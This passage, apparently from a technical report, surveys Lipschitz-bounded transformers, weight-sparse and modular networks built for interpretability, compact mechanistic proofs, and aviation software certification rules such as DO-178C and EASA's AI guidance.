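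Large and colleagues suggested two simpler changes in 2024. One is to replace the addition at each residual connection with a weighted average. In a network with 24 connections, each one keeps 23/24 of its input and adds 1/24 of the block's output. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the network's bound is also 1. If every block has a constant of 2, the bound is about 2.7, whereas ordinary addition would give 3²⁴, or about 282 billion.

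The other change is to divide the attention scores by d, the length of the query, instead of by √d. Dividing by √d is based on the assumption that queries and keys are unrelated. Two random lists of 64 numbers, each with a root mean square (RMS) of 1, typically have a dot product of about 8 in size, but two identical lists have a dot product of 64. Dividing by 64 keeps the score at 1 or below. If the RMS of every query, key and value is at most 1, this attention step has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

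In theory, such restrictions need not severely limit what transformers can represent, since Furuya and colleagues proved that suitably designed Lipschitz transformers can approximate every Lipschitz function with one output. Experiments are needed to determine whether such transformers can learn language well.

### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built transformers with averaged residuals, rescaled attention and no layer normalization. They also limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training.

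A recent optimizer called Muon made this easier. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon makes each update approximately orthogonal and then multiplies it by the learning rate, so a single update can raise a matrix's spectral norm by at most roughly the learning rate. AdamW, the more common optimizer, gives no such limit. With Muon, even ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, strictly caps the norm. If the decay rate is 0.1, growth and shrinkage balance at a norm of 10.

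Their other methods work on a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. The largest one is the spectral norm. Spectral normalization divides the matrix by this norm, which shrinks all the singular values, whereas capping lowers only the large ones. Computing the singular values exactly at each step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues replace the matrix W with W − αWWᵀW, which turns each singular value σ into σ − ασ³, and then apply the same formula with a plus sign to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.2 barely changes. They choose α so that the reduction offsets the largest possible update.

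They calculate the network's Lipschitz bound from the weight norms:

1. Start with embeddings whose RMS is at most 1, and calculate how large the activations, the numbers passed between layers, could become after each block.
2. Use these sizes to bound each attention layer. The bound includes the largest possible value multiplied by the largest possible query or key, so it grows with the square of the activations.
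3. Combine the blocks. If the bound so far is L and the next block has a constant of K, the new bound is 23/24 × L + 1/24 × K × L.

The constraint did little harm to performance on small tasks. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a well-known baseline that was larger and trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. Loosening the bound to about 6 gave their best loss, 1.20.

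They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. The baseline was a version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that enthusiasts have optimised for training speed. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly. The limit is the largest norm allowed for the weight matrices, rescaled for their dimensions.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
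|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 4.13 | 61 |
| Limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
| Limit 8, capped | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.58 | 103 |
| Limit 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than its accuracy suggests. Its loss of 5.05 means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues raised the weight limit to 16 and trained on four times as many tokens (2.8 billion instead of 0.7 billion). That suggests a compute multiplier of about 4, although part of it may come from removing some of the baseline's optimisations. The resulting model still had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

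### What these bounds certify

The certificate formula divides the gap between the top two scores by the bound. If the gap is 5 and the bound is 10²⁶⁴, the certified radius is about 10⁻²⁶⁴. Standard 32-bit numbers can't represent a positive value smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer using them can't store a different input within that radius.

A bound of 10 is far better but still doesn't help with text. With a gap of 5, the formula gives a radius of at most 0.35, while two unrelated embeddings with an RMS of 1 are typically about 1.4 apart. The true guarantee is even weaker because Newhouse and colleagues measure the output by its RMS over about 50,000 scores. A small RMS change can include a large change in two scores, which can cut the radius by a factor of about 220.

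A better bound wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to the input by the largest change to any one token. Altering one token therefore counts the same as altering every token by that amount, so a certificate that covered every possible replacement of one token would also cover replacing all the tokens at once. Any model with such a certificate would give the same answer to every text of that length. At best, a certificate based on this measure could cover replacing words with others that have very similar embeddings.

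Newhouse and colleagues warn that their bounds may be very loose. In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation across 393,000 tokens was only 160, but the calculation allows for much larger ones. If both weight matrices in an MLP have a norm of 16, the block can multiply the size of the activations by about 10, even after averaging. Twelve such MLPs could make them more than a trillion times larger, and the attention layers add further growth. The bound for each attention layer then includes the square of the maximum activation size.

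Small activations on ordinary text do not prove that every input produces small activations. Even with such a proof, the same formulas would give a bound of around 10⁵³ if every weight matrix had a norm of 16 and no activation exceeded an RMS of 1. This remaining size comes from assuming that every layer magnifies the same change as much as it can. Saving a factor of 2 at each of the 24 residual connections would remove only seven of the original bound's 264 zeros. A useful bound for this model would require analysing how the layers interact instead of multiplying their separate worst cases.

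### Constraining weights to stabilise training

Much of the recent work on constrained language models aims for stable training rather than verification. When the weights grow too large, attention scores can explode and ruin a training run, so developers limit the weights. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for a trillion-parameter model, using an optimizer that directly constrains the query and key weights. Constraining some weights is therefore already practical near the frontier, but it doesn't by itself give a Lipschitz bound.

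In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to investigate which weights need limits. The loss was 3.354 with orthogonal attention matrices and MLP matrices allowed to vary in scale, against 3.386 without constraints. When the attention matrices could vary in scale, their largest singular values exploded and training became unstable. Large attention scores make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, which leaves very little gradient to learn from. Yoshihara used few training runs and did not retune the settings for each design, so the small difference in loss is less reliable than the finding of instability.

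An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, kept the overall size of each weight matrix fixed in models with 240 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Their constrained optimizer, MACRO, consistently did better than unconstrained Muon. They also trained a 330-million-parameter model without most of the usual normalization layers. At the highest learning rate, MACRO remained stable but Muon failed. At the best learning rate for each, MACRO reached a loss of 2.739 and Muon 2.813.

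Normalization layers are one of the obstacles to a Lipschitz bound that is useful for certification. If weight limits can provide the same stability, developers could remove those layers. However, An and colleagues kept some simplified normalization, including on the queries and keys, and did not calculate a bound for the whole network.

Image classifiers with good certificates rely on orthogonal matrices, so it would help if these matrices also improved language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, three of whom also developed LipNeXt, tested this in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026). They trained language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, using fourteen variants of the constraint. Fixing the length of each row of a matrix, with a separate learned scale for each row, improved on Muon.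 Also requiring the rows to be orthogonal to one another gave no consistent further benefit, and full orthogonality made the loss substantially worse.

One reason is that orthogonality removes much of a matrix's freedom. A square matrix with 1,000 rows has a million entries, but orthogonality imposes 500,500 conditions on them, leaving about half as many free parameters. Hu and colleagues also tried a milder version that required rows to be orthogonal only within groups of 32. The performance lost to this constraint fell from 0.0052 for the smallest model to 0.0008 for the largest. With much longer training, the smallest model needed about 5% more steps to make up the difference. That is a tiny increase in compute, but the milder version does not keep the whole matrix's spectral norm at 1, so it lacks the guarantee that makes full orthogonality attractive.

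The same researchers re-examined five earlier methods whose developers had credited their gains to orthogonality, and found other causes for all five. POET, for example, led partly because its developers had stored the competing model's weights at low precision. With more precise weights for the competitor, POET's lead shrank from 0.031 to 0.009, and longer training reversed it.

A Lipschitz bound requires only a ceiling on the singular values of a network's matrices, so the matrices need not be orthogonal. In *ManifoldFlow*, Yi and Song (2026) compared networks whose singular values were all fixed at 1 with networks that could learn them within a set range. The flexible networks usually did better, though most of the tests used small recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences. In one of these tests, the learned singular values moved towards the edge of the permitted range.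 Newhouse and colleagues similarly needed a ceiling of 16 to match their baseline, so language models seem to benefit from stretching some directions strongly, which makes a small bound harder to achieve.

### Counting edits instead of distances

For text, a more natural certificate would state how many edits can be made without changing the answer. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) applies the Lipschitz idea to the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If one edit can change the gap between two scores by at most 1, a gap of 2.5 guarantees that two edits can't change the answer. Like the image certificates, this certificate takes only one run of the network to compute.

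Their classifiers are small convolutional networks, not transformers. A convolution processes short stretches of text. Inserting a letter shifts everything after it, but if the network adds up the results from all the stretches, only those that contain the new letter contribute a different value. In a transformer, any token can influence every other token through attention, so one edit can change the results for the whole text.

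On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the method certified 38.8% of the test articles against one edit and 13.9% against two. If the categories are equally large, 13.9% is below the 25% a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ways of verifying such networks, but smoothing by random word deletion can cover several changed words.

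### Which results would change the picture

Brau and colleagues conclude in their October 2026 survey that, to their knowledge, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. This includes image transformers, although Furuya and colleagues list several attempts to certify them. Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

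A model that matched its baseline on internet text with a bound near 10 would be strong evidence against this assessment. The bound should also limit how much a change to a single token matters, because a limit based only on the token that changes most can't certify arbitrary edits. Newhouse and colleagues report no results between a bound of 10 and one of 10¹⁰⁵, so it isn't clear how steeply accuracy falls as the bound tightens. They used only one model size for internet text, so we can't tell from their results how the compute multiplier changes with scale.

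The alternative is to compute a much tighter bound for a model that already performs well. Nobody knows whether the true sensitivity of the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ is closer to 10 or to a million. An attack could provide a first test with little compute, because any small change that moves the scores a lot sets a minimum for the true Lipschitz constant. If that minimum were already in the thousands, no calculation could produce a useful global bound, and the model itself would have to change. If attacks found only low sensitivity, tighter methods would be worth developing.

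## Sparse and modular networks built to be analysed

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a network's output can move, but it doesn't show how the network produces that output. Some researchers instead build networks whose mechanism a person or a program can work out. Their work is a form of mechanistic interpretability, the field that Hendrycks and Hiscott criticise, but they train the network to make the analysis easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several such designs. Some limit the number of non-zero weights, and others limit the number of active neurons or attention connections.

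Researchers usually check an explanation of a mechanism only on sample inputs, so it isn't a proof. But it doesn't need a mathematical specification of the right behaviour, and it can suggest where a model will fail. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, keeping most of the weights at zero. For each token, a transformer passes a list of numbers, called channels, from layer to layer. In an ordinary, dense model, almost every neuron connects to every channel, so one concept can spread over many neurons, and one neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to many unrelated concepts. Giving each neuron only a few connections limits both effects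 and leaves an analyst fewer connections to trace.

The training works as follows:

1. Start with a dense network and update all the weights in the usual way.
2. After each update, keep only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.
3. Over the first half of training, gradually shrink the share of weights that survive until it reaches the target.

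In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, whereas Le and Cao deleted at most 80% of the weights in the networks they pruned for a verifier. Gao and colleagues also keep only the largest quarter of the values at various points inside each layer. They add one dense component, a table of which token tends to follow which, because it is easy to understand and leaves the sparse weights free for other computations.

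### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out from earlier code whether a variable holds a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=".

For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that can do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. The program learns an on-off switch for every node. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The program switches off as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

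Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. The sparse model's circuits had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Freezing a circuit's nodes while the rest of the network kept running severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the task examples.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so 32 of them serve some other purpose.

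Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with only one bracket, as if it were flat. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because the failure lay outside the examples used to find the circuit.

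Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket-counting components had about 1,500 other edges, including those in later layers that the simplified explanation leaves out. An analyst who didn't know the task in advance would struggle to pick out the few edges that matter.

### When the explanation doesn't match the model

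Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. But Drori also showed that the search for circuits can produce ones that the full model doesn't use.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". A correct rule is to use the gender of the first name. Using the opposite gender of the second name also works when one name is male and the other female, but always fails when both have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used something like the correct rule. Drori ran the search 100 times on mixed-gender sentences, with different random starting points. In 77 runs the circuit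 reached the target loss, and many of these circuits followed only the wrong rule.

Drori also searched for a circuit for a nonsensical task, completing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". One with about 30 nodes succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible pronoun task. Freezing thousands of nodes changes the balance between the remaining ones, so a search with enough nodes to choose from can find a circuit for behaviour that the model never learned.

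Drori blames the search procedure rather than sparse training. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to freeze, so that a circuit passes only if it still works under the most damaging combination. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail an existing strict test, in which every irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text.

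Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid having to choose a task by trying to explain one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python rule that identifies such tokens. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. One weight's rule picks out the words "import" and "from".

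They sampled non-zero weights and tested each rule on ten new stretches of text. The table shows how many weights had a rule that passed reliably, and how many had one that passed on the text from which the language model wrote it:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
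| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the cleanest, because they share the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation. Still, 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable explanation, and these weights help produce every answer. A rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The method may undercount the weights that can be explained, because its rules mostly check a few neighbouring tokens and can't express the meaning of a passage. Swapping the language model that writes the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

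### Sparse stand-ins for dense models

Because sparse models need so much computation, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain existing dense models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one and connect the two with "bridges" before every attention layer and every MLP. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, for making the same predictions as the dense model.

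An analyst can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close a string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

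In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which avoids training a second model. Between the two matrices is a row of intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. For instance, a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 1 has 10,000 connections, but a single intermediate unit with 200 connections does the same calculation. Trained matrices are less regular, so the product only approximates them. Yan and colleagues fit the product to the inputs that the original matrix receives on ordinary text.

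When it replaced one matrix at a time, their method matched the accuracy of rival replacements with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. This worked in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters). They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices together only in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), where they had to retrain the non-zero values because small errors across 48 matrices can accumulate.

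Dense models may also contain unnecessary connections. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, which arise because a model passes many concepts through a limited number of channels. Two concepts that never occur together in ordinary text can end up with a strong connection that looks important but is useless or harmful. If researchers could identify these weights, they could delete them and recover a sparse model. That would help an analyst understand how the model handles ordinary text. But an attacker could search for unusual inputs that combine the two concepts, so a proof that covers such inputs must account for the interference.

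A guarantee proved for a sparse stand-in therefore doesn't automatically hold for the original model. As with pruned networks, that would require a proven limit on how far the two models' scores can differ. Bridges and sparse factors only minimise the average error on sample text.

Analysis might not require special designs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that the ordinary neurons of dense language models are as sparse a basis as the features that sparse autoencoders learn. If so, dense models may already offer some of the benefit of networks designed for analysis.

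### Few active neurons instead of few weights

A network with dense weights can be easier to analyse if only a few of its neurons are active at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest outputs for each token and sets the rest to zero. With so many neurons and so few active, each tends to specialise.

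To test this, they gave a language model the passages that most activated a neuron and asked for a description. The language model then used the description to guess which of 20 other passages activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Random guessing would give 50%. In 14 of 15 test sentences, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for its prediction, and the median circuit had 12. The search for these circuits also switches off everything outside them, so Drori's objection may apply.

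The sparse model needs 8,192 neurons per MLP, eight times as many as the 1,024 in a dense model with the same loss. It also has to compute all 8,192 outputs before selecting the largest eight, so having few active neurons doesn't save much of that work.

Sparse features don't always reduce accuracy. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trained a model that matches images with text and represents them with sparse features. On average, its accuracy was 0.5% higher than the dense baseline's on six standard image-classification benchmarks and 0.7% higher on six fine-grained ones. A second sparse version did slightly worse than the first but stayed close to the baseline. Making an existing dense model's features sparse after training reduced accuracy. Sparse features can show what a model recognised in a picture, but not how the model computed those features.

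Readable neurons can also make a proof harder. Suppose the eighth and ninth most active neurons in the story model have outputs of 2.001 and 2.000. A tiny change to the input can reverse their order, and the layer then drops the first neuron's contribution and adds the second's. If those contributions differ, the output jumps, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Modules

Training can also divide a network into parts that a person could study separately. One way is to assign the neurons in each layer to groups and train the network to keep its connections within them. A simple measure of this is the share of the total squared weight that lies on connections inside groups. Suppose two layers have four neurons each, and each layer is divided into two pairs. If the 8 connections inside groups each have a weight of 3 and the 8 between groups each have a weight of 1, the share is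 72/80, or 90%. Rewarding a higher share in the training objective pushes it towards 100%, at which point the groups no longer interact.

Completely separating a network's modules would reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check. If 20 unstable ReLUs fall into two independent groups of ten, and the property concerns each group separately, there are at most 2 × 2¹⁰, or 2,048, cases instead of about a million. The benefit shrinks if the property concerns the sum of the groups' outputs, because both outputs depend on the same input and bounding them separately ignores this. Separation also prevents the network from combining information across groups, and any loss of capability would come from this.

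A high share doesn't show that each group has its own function. Two networks trained on the same task, with their answers averaged, score 100%, yet neither has a distinct function. An analyst has to switch off a group and check whether one kind of behaviour fails while the others survive. Dense models sometimes pass such a test without any modular training. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues found that dense language models rely on a compact set of weights to generate harmful content, and that these weights can be pruned away.

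Frontier developers already use modules in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each large MLP with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers adopt this design because it makes models more capable by giving them more capacity for the same computation. Korznikov and colleagues note that such models routinely widen their MLPs by a factor of 8 to 64 without a proportional increase in compute.

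But training shapes the experts to improve prediction, not to be easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Guo and colleagues that the active units in these models remain polysemantic. So the boundaries between experts are real, but an analyst still finds mixed concepts inside the experts. Gao and colleagues hope that combining experts with sparse weights would reduce both the computation and the mixing of concepts. Routing also poses a problem for verifiers, as it did in the competition's database benchmark. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny change to the input can replace one with the other and make the output jump, as with the story model's eight neurons.

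Companies that sell language models as interpretable by design should be able to show how capable their models are next to an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Comparing models at equal loss isn't enough, because it can leave out the extra resources a model needs, such as the eightfold increase in neurons. The companies should also show that their explanations predict behaviour on new inputs. In the study of single weights, the share of explained weights in the best model fell from 37.3% to 15.0% under that test.

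### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of how a model works can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The aim is to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy over all inputs.

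Each model has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run it on every one. Each additional number in the input would multiply the number of runs by 64. Gross and colleagues therefore studied how the models work. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Among 20, 19, 19 and 19, the number 20 gets about 53% of the weight, so close cases like this one leave the least room for error.

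This explanation lets a proof skip most inputs. One version checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the least favourable order. It then uses the results to bound the accuracy on all the other sequences. Other versions use more of the explanation and simplify the model's matrices further:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
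| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by 25 more points. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

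The bounds weaken because the proof must allow for the worst case in every part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each move a score by 0.1 in either direction. If their effects are independent, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. With 10,000 parts, the typical total is 10 and the worst case is 1,000. Gross and colleagues call the compounding of such errors a key challenge. Even for their one-layer models, the shortest proofs lost a third or more of the accuracy. Similar compounding gave language models Lipschitz bounds with more than a hundred digits.

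*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) suggests that compact proofs could also measure how accurate and simple any mechanistic explanation is, because a wrong explanation leads to a weak or useless bound. A proof would not support Drori's misleading circuits, since it can't freeze the inconvenient nodes at their averages. Weight-sparse models look like a good place to try compact proofs at a larger scale because they have fewer connections to account for. Even so, a proof about the string-closing circuit would have to explain the 32 edges that the circuit doesn't use or bound their worst-case effect.

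### Whether a wider frontier means a falling cost

Gao and colleagues plotted the capability of their models against the size of their circuits. For a given total number of weights, making a model sparser reduced its capability and shrank its circuits. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability. A wider model can arrange the same number of connections in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them. OpenAI concluded in a web article, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But Gao and colleagues write in their paper that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

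Both statements can be true because the plot leaves out computation. Doubling a model's width quadruples the number of entries in a typical weight matrix, and the graphics processor still multiplies the zeros. The frontier moves outward because each model uses more computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability.

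Better engineering could recover part of this. Many neurons die during training, and the program wastes work on zeros. On Nvidia's H100 processor, the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the units that could skip the zeros perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues found that skipping zeros is faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights are non-zero. If running time then falls in proportion to the share of non-zero weights, a model with 0.1% non-zero weights could run about ten times faster, reducing the multiplier to between 10 and 100. Training is harder to speed up, because working out which weights to keep still involves dense matrices.

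Gao and colleagues consider the rest of the gap fundamental. A chip can move densely packed numbers in large blocks, but it has to route scattered ones individually, and the wiring for this takes space from arithmetic units. They conclude that weight-sparse models of this kind can't catch up with dense ones in hardware efficiency. A post on the same work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that weight sparsity comes at "a terrible cost".

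More training doesn't solve the problem either. When Gao and colleagues trained on more tokens, their models predicted code better, but the circuits usually got bigger. They also haven't managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to choose steps in mathematical proofs, with up to 90% of the weights at zero. The sparsest therefore have about 42 million non-zero weights, still in the same range. GPT-3, the 2020 model whose capability Gao and colleagues hope to reach with interpretable models, has 175 billion weights.

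The results for sparse activations also point to a steady cost. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 story models of different widths and sparsity levels, and found that the loss is roughly proportional to

width^(−0.038) × (active neurons)^(−0.015)

Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the model about 2.3 times wider compensates for this. The formula multiplies the effects of active neurons and width, so the factor of 2.3 is the same for narrow and wide models. If the pattern held at larger scales, the compute multiplier for this extra sparsity would stay constant. The formula comes from one kind of small model, so it is weak evidence about frontier models, but it does not support the idea that scaling alone removes the need for extra compute.

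Over the range that Gao and colleagues tested, a developer willing to spend more on a wider sparse model could always gain capability without losing interpretability. This counts against the strongest form of the view that interpretable models are inherently less capable. It is not known whether the pattern continues beyond that range. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is close to the argument of Hendrycks and Hiscott.

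Gao and colleagues see more promise in bridged sparse models that cover only a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and could support a safety case. The deployed model would stay dense, so the analysis would take extra work but would not slow down every answer.

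## What aviation and car regulation give up for assurance

Gao and colleagues would keep the capable model in use and analyse it separately. Aviation, by contrast, usually leaves a capability out of the aircraft until somebody can show that it is safe. People who think a guarantee is worth some lost performance therefore often cite aviation as an industry that accepts that loss and still thrives. Car makers, who also use neural networks to control fast and heavy machines, have accepted much less proof.

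### How the severity of a failure sets the evidence

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C (2011), published by the American standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The answer sets its design assurance level, and the level sets how much evidence the developer must produce:

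| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is something an auditor can check, for example that every requirement has a test and every line of code serves a requirement. Suppose a warning should sound when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. At Level C, the tests must run every line of the warning's code. If a line never runs, either a test is missing or the line does something no requirement calls for. Level B also requires tests where the whole condition is true and tests where it is false. Level A also requires tests showing that each half of the condition can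 change the result by itself, which takes at least three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sets requirements for how developers build software and how thoroughly they check it. It doesn't assign software a failure rate, because testing can't show that the rate is low enough. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If software runs for n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig.

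### Why learned components fit badly

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe where this scheme fails. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they want a workable route to approval. A line of code can be traced to a requirement, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37. Coverage becomes meaningless because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%, and a network with useless weights would pass the same check as a good one.

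The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found the same break in the design process. Engineers normally derive each part's requirements from those of the system above it and justify every step. With a learned component, "those links are broken", according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Conventional methods still apply to the program that runs the network, but they can only show that the flight computer runs the network as trained, not that the network is any good. The FAA concludes that closing this gap will require new assurance methods, which may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods.

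### The rules for machine learning in aircraft

Nobody has finished writing those new methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose to write guidance before approving applications, and it sorts AI systems into three levels of autonomy. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers the first two. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance Level A or B. A developer can't avoid these limits by calling the network a minor part of a larger system, because the network has to meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

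In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a third issue for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and Level 3 operations in which the human may be remote or absent. The rules are being developed separately. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September EASA had not published its responses or a second proposal with requirements for each area of aviation.

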